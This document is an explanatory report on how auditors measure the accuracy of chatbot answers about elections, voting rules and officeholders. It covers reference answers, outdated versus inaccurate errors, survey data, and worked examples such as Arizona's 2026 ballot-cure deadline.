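# Measuring how reliably chatbots answer questions about elections, officials and voting rules

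## Civic facts that change and how chatbots come to get them wrong

People ask chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude questions about government, such as who their member of Congress is, how to vote by mail, or who is running for sheriff. The answers are civic facts, meaning facts about government or elections that a person may act on. Elections, legislatures and courts keep changing these facts, so an answer that was correct when it was written may be wrong by the time a voter reads it. Researchers, newsrooms and nonprofits have begun to audit chatbots by asking them civic questions and comparing their answers with official sources. Many of these audits date from the months before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026.

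Suppose a voter in an invented state asks a chatbot, "What is the last day I can register for the November election?" State law lets people register until 15 days before an election, so the answer is October 19. On September 1, the governor signs a bill that immediately moves the deadline to 29 days before, and the answer becomes October 5. A chatbot that replies "October 19" is right in August but wrong in September, and a voter who relies on the September reply and registers on October 12 is a week late.

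A fact's validity period runs from the day it becomes true to the day another fact replaces it. The validity period for the October 19 deadline ended on September 1. If a court then blocks the new law on September 20, October 19 becomes correct again and a new validity period starts. Nobody can grade a chatbot's answer to a question about the deadline without knowing what day the chatbot gave it.

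### Officeholders, voting rules and ballots

Public offices change hands mostly on a timetable. Members of the US House serve two years, presidents and most governors four, and senators six, so a name usually stays correct for years. Deaths, resignations and appointments can change who holds an office at any time. Election winners also take office after election day. Those who win House races in November 2026 take their seats on January 3, 2027, and until then the outgoing member is still the correct answer to "Who is my representative?" The authoritative record comes from the office or body itself, such as the Clerk of the House for representatives, the governor's office for the governor, and the county for its own officials. No single official publisher covers every level of government.

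Voting rules and dates are less regular. Federal law forbids most states to close registration more than 30 days before a federal election. Within that limit each state sets its own deadline, and some states register voters on election day. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, reports that voting rules differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. ISD chose its ten test states partly because they had recently changed their rules or had pending lawsuits or bills that might change them. Dates also expire without any change in the law. On November 4, a voter who asks for the registration deadline means the one for the next election, so the deadline for the November 3 election is no longer a useful answer.

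State election offices and county and municipal clerks are the authoritative publishers of these facts. *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by States United, a US nonprofit that works on elections, explains that the office that publishes a registration deadline also administers it, so a change appears there first. This is a good reason to check answers against state sites, though States United concedes that the sites vary in quality. Rules also differ by place. In ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026), Kris Warner, West Virginia's secretary of state, pointed out that seven other states also have a Harrison County. A voter who types the county but forgets the state may get a rule that is correct only for another state.

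The contents of a ballot go out of date the fastest. While filing is open, the list of candidates can change on any working day, and afterwards withdrawals, primaries and lawsuits change it again. When States United collected its answers in early 2026, at least nine people had declared for governor of Arizona and more were still filing. California had 61 candidates for governor, according to *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a New York Times story that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer. States must send ballots to military and overseas voters 45 days before a federal election, but even then the list is not quite final. In September 2024, North Carolina's courts ordered Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s name off ballots that counties had already printed. State filing records and the county's sample ballot are the authoritative sources for who is running. The word "candidate" is also ambiguous, because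 a person can declare without filing, or file without qualifying.

Some voters avoid the problem by giving the chatbot a photo of their ballot. The Times story describes people in Los Angeles and Baltimore who did this with Claude. The names then come from the official document, and the chatbot supplies only the information about each candidate.

### From question to reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a network of numerical parameters that a company adjusts over an enormous quantity of text until the network predicts each next word well. The model picks up civic facts as a by-product of this training. If thousands of pages put "15 days" near a state's name and the words "registration deadline", then "15 days" becomes a likely continuation when a user asks about that deadline. The model has no table that lists each fact with its start and end dates.

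The training data contain little or nothing from after a certain date, the training cutoff. Companies spend months refining and testing a model before release and then keep it in service for months more, so voters often ask questions of a model whose cutoff was well before the current election season. If the invented state's new law came after the cutoff, the model has learned only the old deadline. A model can also give an outdated answer when the change came before the cutoff. Because years of web pages give 15 days and only a few weeks of pages give 29, the older figure may remain the more likely continuation.

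A chatbot's software usually adds material to a user's question, such as standing instructions and today's date. A programmer who queries the same model through its API, the interface for software, may have to supply these. Without the date, the year of "the November election" is unclear, and the reply may be about the wrong election.

The next step is deciding whether to search the web, which most public chatbots can now do but don't do for every question. Sometimes the user turns search on, sometimes the company's software triggers it for certain topics, and often the model itself generates either a reply or a search request. Nothing in a learned fact shows that it changed last month, so a chatbot that skips the search gives October 19 as fluently as it would have in August.

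If the system does search, it turns the question into a query, a search engine ranks pages, and the software passes text from some of them to the model. This process, called retrieval, can supply outdated information in several ways. The query may leave out the year or the state. The search engine may hold a copy of the official page from before the change, or rank a much-linked news story from July above the September notice. The official page itself may not have been updated yet.

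States United regards the lag in candidate lists as structural, because systems that retrieve information periodically will always trail the filings. That is true of chatbots that rely on a stored copy of the web, but much less so of those that open the state's filing list when a user asks a question, so the lag depends on how a company builds retrieval.

Sometimes there is no good page for a chatbot to find. Democracy Works' *AI and Our Elections Trust Problem* (2026) warns of "data voids", places where election offices post little that software can read, so rumours or deliberate falsehoods fill the search results. Democracy Works recommends connecting chatbots to election data, which it supplies to technology companies, so it has an interest in that remedy. Its account of how data voids cause errors is still plausible, especially for small counties.

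Last, the model writes the reply word by word, drawing on both the retrieved text and its learned knowledge. The retrieved page may give October 5 while the learned knowledge still points to October 19, or one page may list the deadlines for a primary and a general election and the reply may use the wrong one. The reply can also lose conditions when it summarises, keeping "by October 5" but omitting "the office must receive the form by 5 p.m." A link under the reply does not prove that the linked page supports it. States United cites a study, commissioned by The New York Times, of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results. Depending on the model, between 37 and 56 percent of the answers had sources that did not support them. The study used general questions, not election questions.

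### Kinds of error

Before grading a reply, an auditor writes a reference answer, which gives the correct answer from official sources and the date the auditor checked it. For the invented state on September 15, the reference answer is October 5. The examples below are invented replies to voters there on that day.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated answer | Once correct, but given as current after its validity period has ended | "You can register until October 19." |
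| Inaccurate answer | Contradicts the reference answer and is not merely outdated | "You can register until October 26," a date no law ever set |
| Incomplete answer | States correct facts but omits something the person needs in order to act | "Register by October 5," without the rule that the form must arrive by that day |
| Misleading error | Could cost someone a vote, through a wrong deadline, day or required step | "You must bring a passport to register," where a driving licence is enough |
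| Non-answer | A refusal, an error message, or a reply that does not give the fact asked for | "I can't help with questions about elections." |

"Misleading error" describes a consequence, so it overlaps with the other terms. The answer "October 19" is both outdated and misleading. The name of a county treasurer who left in June is outdated but will hardly keep anyone from voting. A date that is too early can also do harm, because a voter who asks on October 2 and reads that registration closed on October 1 may give up. The think tank Demos found real cases when it tested AI services before the Scottish parliamentary election of May 2026. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check* (2026) reports that some replies gave wrong election dates and some falsely told voters that they needed identification at the polling station.

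A wrong answer counts as outdated if it was once correct, and as inaccurate otherwise. For example, a chatbot might say in December 2026 that a newly elected House member already holds the seat. That answer is inaccurate because it has never been correct, even though it will be in January.

Incomplete answers are the hardest to define because every reply omits something. A list of eight of the nine candidates contains no false statement but still fails a voter who wants the ninth. States United also faults replies that don't direct the voter to the state's election website. Under this report's definition, such a reply is incomplete only if the voter needs the website to act.

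A non-answer is not always a failure. A chatbot that doesn't know a voter's address cannot name the right polling place, and States United says the only responsible reply is to refer the voter to the official lookup tool.

Published figures often merge these categories. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026), a TIME article, describes a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. An answer that left out a web link and one that gave an expired deadline would both count, but only the expired deadline is likely to keep someone from voting.

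### How many people ask

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,273 adults from October 12 to 18, 2026. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8 percent were using chatbots "for information related to the 2026 elections". The National Conference on Citizenship, a US nonprofit that promotes civic participation, has published a far higher figure of two in five.

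The gap between two such numbers is hard to interpret without knowing what each survey counted. Pew asked only about one kind of tool, one election, and use at the time of the interview. Broader wording yields a much higher figure, even in the same country and year. In April 2026, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 adults about using chatbots to inform themselves about politics in general, with no time limit. According to its *Views on AI in elections* (2026), roughly 56 percent answered "never", which leaves up to 44 percent who do so at least occasionally.

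The share of people who use chatbots for election information also depends on who is counted. Pew's figure is 8 percent of all adults but 15 percent of chatbot users, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a report by the local news site FingerLakes1.com. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) also gives a figure of 15 percent, but this is the share of registered voters in a May poll who planned to seek political information from chatbots. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute found that 32 percent of chatbot users, or 13 percent of eligible voters, had used chatbots to look for information relevant to their vote in the 2024 general election.

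Pew's breakdown is the most useful evidence on civic facts. Among the 8 percent, 76 percent looked for candidates' positions and 40 percent wanted information about registration, polling places or voting by mail. The second group is about 3 percent of adults, or eight or nine million people. This estimate is rough because it rests on 427 respondents, with a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points, and misses anyone who first asked in the last two weeks before the election.

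Records of actual conversations show users asking the same sort of question. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, summarise work by Jonathan Nagler of New York University on two collections of chatbot queries, one from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and one of donated ChatGPT conversations. Between 5 and 18 percent of the queries were political, and users asked for facts, such as the date of the election, much more often than for judgements. Bode and Groome call this share consistent with Pew's 8 percent, but the comparison is weak because Nagler counted queries and Pew counted people. A few users with many political questions could account for a large share of the queries.

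AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that the share of US adults who use chatbots daily to get "information about the government" rose from 6 percent in 2024 to 11 percent in 2026. The share who use AI-powered search results daily for the same purpose rose from 7 to 15 percent. Pew's October question covered only chatbots, so it may miss many of these people. A voter who types "registration deadline" into Google can get an AI-written answer without opening a chatbot, and in an earlier Pew survey, 60 percent of US adults said they read such summaries.

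## Choosing the questions and fixing the correct answers

Nobody can ask a chatbot every question a voter might, so an audit's error rate describes only the questions the auditor chose. Two careful auditors testing the same chatbot in the same week can get very different rates if one asks for the date of election day and the other asks about a deadline that a court moved last month. The rate also depends on the reference answers. An auditor who copied an old deadline from a county website will mark correct replies as wrong.

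### Where questions come from

The simplest set is a fixed list that the auditor repeats for every state, with questions such as "What is the last day to register?" and "Do I need identification to vote in person?" Ten questions for 50 states make 500 prompts. The auditor can compare states, and can repeat the list a year later to see whether the answers have improved. Weighting each state by its number of voters gives a national error rate for those ten questions. However, the list leaves out rules that only one state has, and some questions don't apply everywhere. North Dakota has no voter registration, so the correct answer to the first question there is that voters don't need to register.

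Election officials can help auditors choose questions. For its 2026 audit, ISD wrote seven standard questions for every state and eight more per state about unusual laws and recent or expected changes. It consulted current and former election officials to make sure the questions reflected voters' real concerns. Officials see which ballots their offices reject and hear from voters who missed a deadline, so they can tell an auditor which rules cause voters trouble. Questions based on their advice are good for finding dangerous errors, but the error rate on them is probably higher than on ordinary questions. They may also leave out topics that confuse people who never call the office.

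An auditor should also ask about the same rule in more than one way, as ISD's results for Utah show. Utah requires mail voters to give four digits of an ID number, but officials still count a ballot without them if they can verify the signature. Of the 12 replies to a direct question about the digits, 10 mentioned this fallback. Of the 36 replies to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits and only four explained the fallback. An audit that asked only the direct question would have made the chatbots look well informed about the rule.

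Auditors can use search engines to find voters' own wording. Google's autocomplete suggests ways to finish a phrase as a user types it, drawing largely on what other people have searched for. Copying these suggestions word for word keeps the short, vague phrasing that a researcher might tidy up. The suggestions come without counts, however, so an auditor can't tell a phrase that a million people typed from one that a thousand typed. People also write differently to a chatbot, often in full sentences with details of their own situation. And Google announced in 2020 that it would remove suggestions that could pass for claims about voting methods or requirements, so autocomplete may offer few phrases on those subjects.

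Questions about polling places, districts and complete ballots need real addresses, and The Washington Post built its test around them. Drawing addresses at random from a list of registered voters comes closer to sampling the electorate than any of the other methods. It takes a lot of work because the auditor must get a reference answer for each address from the official lookup tool. Those answers also become outdated when a legislature or the voters adopt new districts, as happened in Texas and California in 2025. Typing a private person's home address into a commercial chatbot also raises a privacy problem. Using library or town hall addresses avoids this problem, but those addresses are not a random sample of voters.

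None of these methods measures how often voters ask each question. Auditors could estimate that from records of real conversations, such as the queries Jonathan Nagler studied, and give common questions more weight. They should still include rare questions, because a voter with an unusual problem may have no one else to ask late at night.

Some question sets focus on one election or one group of voters. In 2024, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford tested chatbots with questions about that year's UK general election, including some from published fact-checks. The same year, the Center for Democracy & Technology tested five chatbots with questions about voting with a disability, and more than a third of the answers contained false information (*CDT Research Shows AI Chatbots Serve Up Election Misinformation*, 2024).

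### Mixing changed and unchanged facts

Suppose a chatbot errs on 4 percent of questions about facts that have been stable for years and on 40 percent of questions about facts that changed in the past year. Its overall error rate then depends on the mix:

overall rate = (share of changed facts × 40%) + (share of unchanged facts × 4%)

The overall rate is 22 percent if half the questions concern changed facts and 7.6 percent if a tenth do. The chatbot is equally good in both audits, and each figure is correct for its own question set. To estimate the rate voters encounter, the auditor would need to know what share of voters' questions concern recently changed facts, which is hard to learn without records of what voters ask.

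An auditor should therefore ask about both changed and unchanged facts and report the two error rates separately. With only changed facts, the auditor cannot tell whether a chatbot is out of date or unreliable about voting in general, and with only unchanged facts, a chatbot with no information about new laws could still get full marks. The cleanest comparison uses pairs, such as the registration deadline in a state that has just moved it and in a similar state that has not. Over enough pairs, the difference between the two error rates is a fair estimate of how much the change increased errors.

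Varying the age of the legal changes also helps, because a chatbot may handle a two-year-old law well and still miss one from last month. A few questions should concern laws that a governor has signed but that are not yet in effect, because a chatbot can also apply a new rule too early.

States differ in how many of their voting rules have changed recently, so the choice of states affects how many questions involve recent changes. ISD chose its ten states partly for such changes, and it warns that its results reflect higher-risk conditions and do not estimate typical performance nationwide. Weighting the ten states by population would not produce a national estimate, because the sample includes no states with settled rules. The choice is sensible for an audit that looks for failures, as long as nobody quotes the result as the share of wrong answers American voters get when they ask chatbots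 about elections.

### The Innovating for the Public Good study

The largest of the 2026 audits covered places chosen for their close races. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a US nonprofit, commissioned the study, and Dewey Digital, part of the consulting firm Dewey Square Group, conducted it. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, by IFPG's founder, Gardner (2026), summarises the second interim report, *AI Midterms Part 2*. By then, Dewey Digital had analysed 151,872 answers, containing 1,571,181 citations, from seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity, and Google's AI search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. IFPG's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) gives the collection period as July 24 to October 20.

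The questions were about 63 races for the House, the Senate and governorships that two forecasting groups, The Cook Political Report and Sabato's Crystal Ball, rated "Toss-up" or "Lean" in July. Researchers took the prompts from top Google autocomplete suggestions and kept the exact wording. The prompts covered voting rules, projected winners, candidates' policies, backgrounds and controversies, and comparisons between candidates. For ten races, the researchers added questions based on common attacks on the Democratic candidates. From September, they also asked four of the questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas.

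In a sample from October, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics stated a fact that was outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent contained misleading errors. If the misleading answers are all among the 13.9 percent, they make up about four in ten of the wrong answers. Across all subjects, 5.1 percent of answers had at least one clear factual error, and 10.9 percent had a clear error or a misleading claim.

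The error rates come only from the October sample, not the whole collection of 151,872 answers. Gardner does not give that sample's size, and the precision of the 13.9 percent figure depends heavily on it. The margin of error would be nearly 5 percentage points either way with 200 randomly chosen voting answers, but about 1.5 points with 2,000.

The products differed widely on voting questions. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors across the study. If each product gave the same number of voting answers, the other four averaged about 7 percent, given the overall rate of 13.9 percent. The overall rate therefore describes no single product well and is little help to a voter who uses only Claude or only Gemini. Gardner's summary lists the products but not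 the model versions or search settings, either of which could explain part of the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

The main problem in Spanish was non-answers, which made up 32 percent of replies to voting questions, compared with 14 percent of replies to the same questions in English. Only 15 percent of the citations to official sources in Spanish replies led to a page in Spanish. The gap in non-answers between the two languages is large, but it is based on at most four questions in three states.

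Organising the study by electoral race may have counted the same error about voting rules several times. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of an NPR story, gives the example of Claude stating registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. Michigan sets those deadlines for the whole state. If the researchers asked about them for each close race in Michigan, a single error about state law would have produced several wrong answers, and the sample would contain fewer independent facts than answers. The final report could show whether this happened by listing errors by state and rule as well as by answer.

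The 63 races are also a small part of the roughly 500 contests for the House, the Senate and governorships in 2026. Close races attract news coverage and campaign money, so chatbots may find more about them than about safe seats. The effect on answers about voting rules is harder to guess, because a state's deadline is the same in safe and close districts.

The study had more than one purpose. Tim Chambers, who heads Dewey Digital, said it would help people "prepare for AI strategies", and the attack questions concerned only Democratic candidates. Campaigns could use such data to try to influence how chatbots describe them. Anyone can check the figures on voting rules against state law once the questions, replies and reference answers are public, so the study's other uses are no reason to distrust those figures. IFPG promised a final report for early November with the full methodology, more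 than 300,000 answers and nearly 3 million citations.

### Writing a reference answer

The auditor should write the reference answers before anyone reads the chatbots' replies, because a fluent reply can make a wrong date look right. The auditor first records the place, election and kind of voter each question refers to, since a question like "When is the deadline?" has no single correct answer without them. Next, the auditor finds the office that administers the rule and traces the rule from the office's web page to the law, court order or notice it is based on. The auditor then records the exact passage and the date of the check, and saves a copy of the page.

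Each correct answer also needs a validity period, which starts when the rule takes effect. That can be months after the governor signs it. In early 2026, Arizona's legislature voted to move that year's primary from August 4 to July 21. According to Votebeat's *Arizona primary to move up 2 weeks under bipartisan legislation* (2026), the bill needed a two-thirds vote to take effect immediately. Otherwise it would have taken effect 90 days after the session ended, probably after the primary. The bill got the two-thirds vote, and the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2022* (2026) records the governor's approval on February 6. August 4 was therefore the correct answer on February 5 and outdated the next day. The auditor also records the old date so that a grader can tell an outdated answer from an inaccurate one.

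News stories are useful for noticing such a change but less useful for dating it. Votebeat says in one place that the governor signed on February 5 and in another that he signed on a Friday, which was February 6.

For every question, ISD's researchers compiled the basic fact together with the deadlines, procedures, exceptions and possible upcoming changes that they considered essential to a complete answer. Such a list can grow too long for any chatbot to cover. It is better to decide in advance which items a voter needs in order to act, count a reply as incomplete if it omits any of them, and treat the rest as optional. For example, a voter who asks about a deadline needs to know whether officials go by the postmark or the day of arrival, but the history of the law is optional.

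The record should also list pending lawsuits and bills, with the answer each would produce and the date of the next hearing or vote. Courts can change the correct answer while the wording of the statute stays the same. For its question about mistakes on Pennsylvania mail ballots, ISD relied on a 2025 court ruling that an auditor who read only the election code could have missed. The court ruled that a missing or wrong date on the envelope cannot by itself disqualify an otherwise valid ballot.

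A second person should then answer the question from official sources without seeing the first person's answer. If the answers differ, the two compare sources and often find an exception that one of them overlooked. Finding more websites that agree is a weaker check, because the sites may have copied one another. In October 2026, for example, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted to fabricating survey data. Innovating for the Public Good found that the firm's numbers had by then spread through well-known polling sites into 869 chatbot answers about 15 races. An auditor who checked those answers against three such sites could have found the same fabricated numbers on all three.

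Last, the auditor checks every reference answer again on the day of collection. Rereading a few dozen saved pages takes an afternoon, and software can flag any that have changed. A study that collects answers for months, as Dewey Digital's did, needs a dated series of reference answers so a grader can compare a reply from August with the law in August.

#### When official pages disagree or are stale

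Two official pages that seem to conflict may be about different things, such as a primary and a general election, or this year and last. If they do conflict, the auditor can usually settle the matter by legal rank. A court order in force overrides the statute it addresses, and a later act normally overrides an earlier one where the two clash. The text of a law counts for more than any summary or web page that explains it. A county is the best authority on local details it sets itself, such as its office hours.

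If the conflict remains, the auditor should write to the office that will apply the rule and keep the reply. If that doesn't settle the conflict before collection begins, the auditor should exclude the question from the error rate and report the conflict separately. It would be unfair to mark a chatbot wrong for telling the voter about the disagreement and advising them to act by the earlier date, since that is good advice.

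When an official page is out of date, the reference answer still follows the law in force. A chatbot that accurately repeats the page is giving the voter outdated information. The auditor records the outdated page, which helps to explain the error later, and tells the office responsible for it. Telling the office during collection may change later replies, but if the page could cause people to lose their votes in a coming election, the auditor should report it at once and note the date.

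Some outdated documents can still be used legally. Arizona's 2026 act, for example, let candidates submit petition signatures on forms that still listed the old primary date, August 4. A chatbot that finds one of these forms could give voters the wrong date even though the form is genuine.

### Arizona's deadline for fixing a signature

A question about Arizona's rule on mismatched signatures calls for most of these precautions. A voter who returns a ballot by mail signs the envelope, and officials compare that signature with the one in the voter's registration record. According to the ACLU of Arizona's *What is ballot curing?*, if the two don't match, the county tries to reach the voter by mail, phone, text message or email. The voter then has a short time to confirm the signature, which election officials call "curing" the ballot.

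Official documents contain four different answers to how long that time is:

| Official document | Time to cure | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Section 16-550 of the state code | Five business days after an election with a federal office | A temporary law overrides it through 2026 |
| House Bill 2785 of 2024 | Five calendar days | The temporary law, in force for 2026 |
| House summary of the 2026 bill | Seven calendar days | The enacted text does not contain this change |
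| Maricopa County notice from 2025 | Three business days | It concerned a local election |

The Arizona Legislature's *16-550. Receipt of voter's ballot; cure period; tracking system* is the permanent statute, and the first place a careful person would look. In 2024, however, the legislature passed *House Bill 2785* (2024), which includes a temporary rule. For elections in 2024, 2025 and 2026 that include a federal office, voters have until the fifth calendar day after the election to fix, or "cure", a problem with their ballot. The summary that the Arizona Legislature (2024) sent to the governor describes the rule as "session law", meaning that it is binding but does not amend the permanent code. An auditor or a chatbot can therefore read the official code correctly and still get the 2026 deadline wrong.

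Lawmakers reconsidered the cure deadline in 2026, when they moved the primary. According to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives, the bill would have changed the deadline to seven calendar days for general elections with a federal office. According to a later Senate summary, a committee removed the changes to the cure period. In the enacted House Bill 2022, the seven days apply instead to checking provisional ballots from people who have moved within their county. Section 9 of the act keeps the temporary 2024 rule, which switched the cure deadline from business days to calendar days, in force for every 2026 election with a federal office.

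The three-business-day period comes from a notice by the Maricopa County Recorder's Office about the local elections of November 4, 2025. The notice was correct for those elections, because the permanent code sets that shorter period when no federal office is on the ballot, but it gives a voter in 2026 the wrong deadline.

A law firm's calendar helps check how the days are counted. Holtzman Vogel's *2026 Arizona Election Calendar* lists Sunday, July 26, the fifth calendar day after the July 21 primary, as the last day to cure a signature. Counting the same way from Tuesday, November 3, gives a deadline of Sunday, November 8. Counting five business days would give Tuesday, November 10.

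An auditor who planned to collect replies on October 1, 2026, could write the record like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | "I live in Phoenix, Arizona. If the signature on my mail ballot for the November 2026 election doesn't match, what is the last day I can fix it?" |
| Reference answer | Sunday, November 8, 2026, the fifth calendar day after the election |
| Official source | Laws 2024, chapter 1, section 22, as amended; House Bill 2022 (2026), section 9 |
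| Date checked | October 1, 2026 |
| Validity period | From February 2024 through the 2026 elections, for elections with a federal office |
| Exceptions | Elections without a federal office have a different deadline; an envelope with no signature needs a separate question |
| Pending changes | Search court orders and new legislation on the day of collection, and record the result |
| Needed in order to act | The deadline, and that the voter must confirm the signature with the county |
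| Outdated answer to watch for | "Five business days after the election", or Tuesday, November 10 |

The auditor should ask what time the county office closes that Sunday and record it, since a voter who arrives later may be too late. The record should also include the methods of curing. The Arizona Secretary of State describes one called Text2Cure, in which the voter receives a link by text message, uploads a photo of a driver's licence or state identification card and verifies the signature electronically. Because the question is only about the date, a reply can be complete without mentioning Text2Cure.

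With this record, a grader can sort the likely replies. "Sunday, November 8" is correct. "Five business days" is outdated and also misleading, because a voter who relies on it and responds on Monday will miss the deadline and lose their vote. "Seven calendar days" is inaccurate, since that version never became law. "Friday, November 6", the third business day, is also inaccurate, though a voter who follows it will respond in time. "Five days" is harder to grade because it doesn't specify calendar or business days. The auditor might accept it, since most readers would assume calendar days, but should decide before seeing which chatbots gave that answer.

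In ISD's audit, every chatbot except Gemini gave the outdated answer, which also appears on unofficial websites that look current. Bureauify, a guide to government paperwork, gives the deadline as five business days on a page where the entry for Maricopa County has a "last checked" date of June 26, 2026. Such a date doesn't show that anyone compared the deadline with the law.

Votebeat reports that five business days will apply again from 2027. An auditor who reuses the 2026 record after that will mark the correct answer as outdated.

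## Testing answers about who holds office

Answers about who holds an office are easier to grade than answers about ballot deadlines. The correct answer is usually one name, the same for everyone in the place, and public records give the date the previous holder left office. An auditor can ask about hundreds of offices and use software to sort the wrong answers into former holders and people who never held the post. Choosing which offices to ask about is harder, because most have not changed hands recently and a chatbot with year-old information will still get those right.

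### The broadcasters' study of 2025

The best-known mistakes about officeholders appeared in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of news questions by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, each put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which could search the web. The questions came from real audience searches and ranged from "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" to "Who is the Pope?" Journalists graded about 3,000 answers, 2,709 of them to the shared questions, and judged each by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

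Of those 2,709 answers, 45 percent had at least one significant issue, and 20 percent had a significant accuracy problem, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader. Serious sourcing problems, such as links that did not support the claims, affected 31 percent of the answers and contributed more to the 45 percent figure than wrong facts did. The four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, from 18 to 22 percent.

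Neither percentage is an error rate for officeholders, since few of the questions were about them. But the study includes several wrong names, and the dates show how long each had been out of date:

| Wrong answer | Correct holder and first day | Date of the answer | Time since the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Francis (ChatGPT) | Leo XIV, May 8, 2025 | May 28, 2025 | 20 days |
| Pope Francis (Gemini) | Leo XIV, May 8, 2025 | May 29, 2025 | 21 days |
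| Pope Francis (Copilot) | Leo XIV, May 8, 2025 | May 30, 2025 | 22 days |
| Olaf Scholz as German chancellor (ChatGPT) | Friedrich Merz, May 6, 2025 | May 24 to June 10, 2025 | 18 to 35 days |
| Paul Van Tigchelt as Belgian justice minister (Gemini) | Annelies Verlinden, February 3, 2025 | May 24 to June 10, 2025 | About 4 months |
| Jens Stoltenberg as NATO secretary general (ChatGPT) | Mark Rutte, October 1, 2024 | May 24 to June 10, 2025 | About 8 months |

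Copilot's answer about the Pope also gave the date of Francis's death, April 21, and linked to his Dutch Wikipedia page. A failed search can't fully explain the mistake, since the answer included a fact that contradicted its main claim. Timing is a weaker excuse for the mistake about Stoltenberg, because Rutte had replaced him the previous autumn.

The mistakes about Scholz and Stoltenberg came in answers to questions from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW). DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that 29 percent of the answers its journalists graded had notable accuracy problems. The EBU and BBC write that ChatGPT "referred to" the two men by their old titles, which suggests the names came up in passing. An audit limited to the question "Who is the chancellor?" would miss that kind of error, and the same chatbot might even answer that question correctly.

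It is unclear how often the assistants named the wrong Pope. The 22 broadcasters produced 23 sets of answers, because the Finnish broadcaster Yle graded answers in two languages, so each question had up to 92 answers. The EBU and BBC list the six questions whose answers most often had significant problems other than sourcing, and the six whose answers had them least often. The Pope question is on neither list, so between 18 and 38 percent of its answers should have had such problems, which include missing context as well as wrong names.

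The broadcasters' questions also differed from what most people type because each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. When Yle asked its question about the papacy in Swedish, ChatGPT cited the Wikipedia article about Yle, so the request may have made some searches worse.

The EBU appears not to have repeated the study in 2026. When it published the results in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the October 2025 figures at an event in Geneva, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The study tested products that ran on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now several generations old. Its results are good evidence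 that search does not prevent chatbots from giving outdated names, but they are not a reliable estimate of how often today's chatbots do so.

### Building a large test from Wikidata

A test about officeholders needs many offices and the dates each changed hands. Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, has both in a form that software can read. Its entry for a state or country can list every head of government, with start and end dates for each.

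The auditor downloads these lists, notes the date of the copy, and puts each office's holders in chronological order to show when each name was the correct answer. A template then turns each office into a question, such as "Who is the governor of Pennsylvania?" The current name becomes the provisional reference answer, and the former names are used to detect outdated answers. The auditor also needs other forms of each name, or the software will mark "Joshua Shapiro" wrong when the database has "Josh Shapiro".

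Lists of officeholders need cleaning before they are used for testing. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, kept a handover only if it passed four automatic checks. The old holder's term had to run directly up to the new holder's, the old holder had to have served for a minimum time, the office had to have exactly one holder at a time, and each person needed a standard English name. No human review was required, but the researchers released a sample of 200 records for others to check by hand.

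Wikidata can be out of date too. If nobody has entered last week's resignation, a chatbot that names the new official will look wrong. Auditors should use Wikidata to find offices and former holders, but confirm the current name with the office itself. Checking every office that changed hands recently is worth the time, even if auditors check only a sample of the rest. Wikidata's lists of county offices are often incomplete, so auditors may have to build their own from county websites.

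### Sorting wrong names

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, used Wikidata to write 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. They tested six open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, none of which could search the web. The largest had 9 billion parameters. The models' training cutoffs ran from September 2022 to June 2024. The researchers used a copy of Wikidata from April 2026, so they could tell which facts had changed after each model's cutoff.

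They classify answers by whether the fact changed after the cutoff and by whose name the model gives. In the invented example below, Ames was governor until 2019, Brandt from 2019 to January 2023, and Cole since then. Someone asks in 2026 who the governor is.

| Class | Model's cutoff | Answer | In this report's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | 2024 | Cole | Correct |
| Anachronism | 2024 | Ames or Brandt | Outdated |
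| Stale recall | 2022 | Ames, who left before the cutoff | Outdated |
| Obsolete-current | 2022 | Brandt, who was in office at the cutoff | Outdated |
| Confabulation | 2022 | Dunn, who never held the office | Inaccurate |

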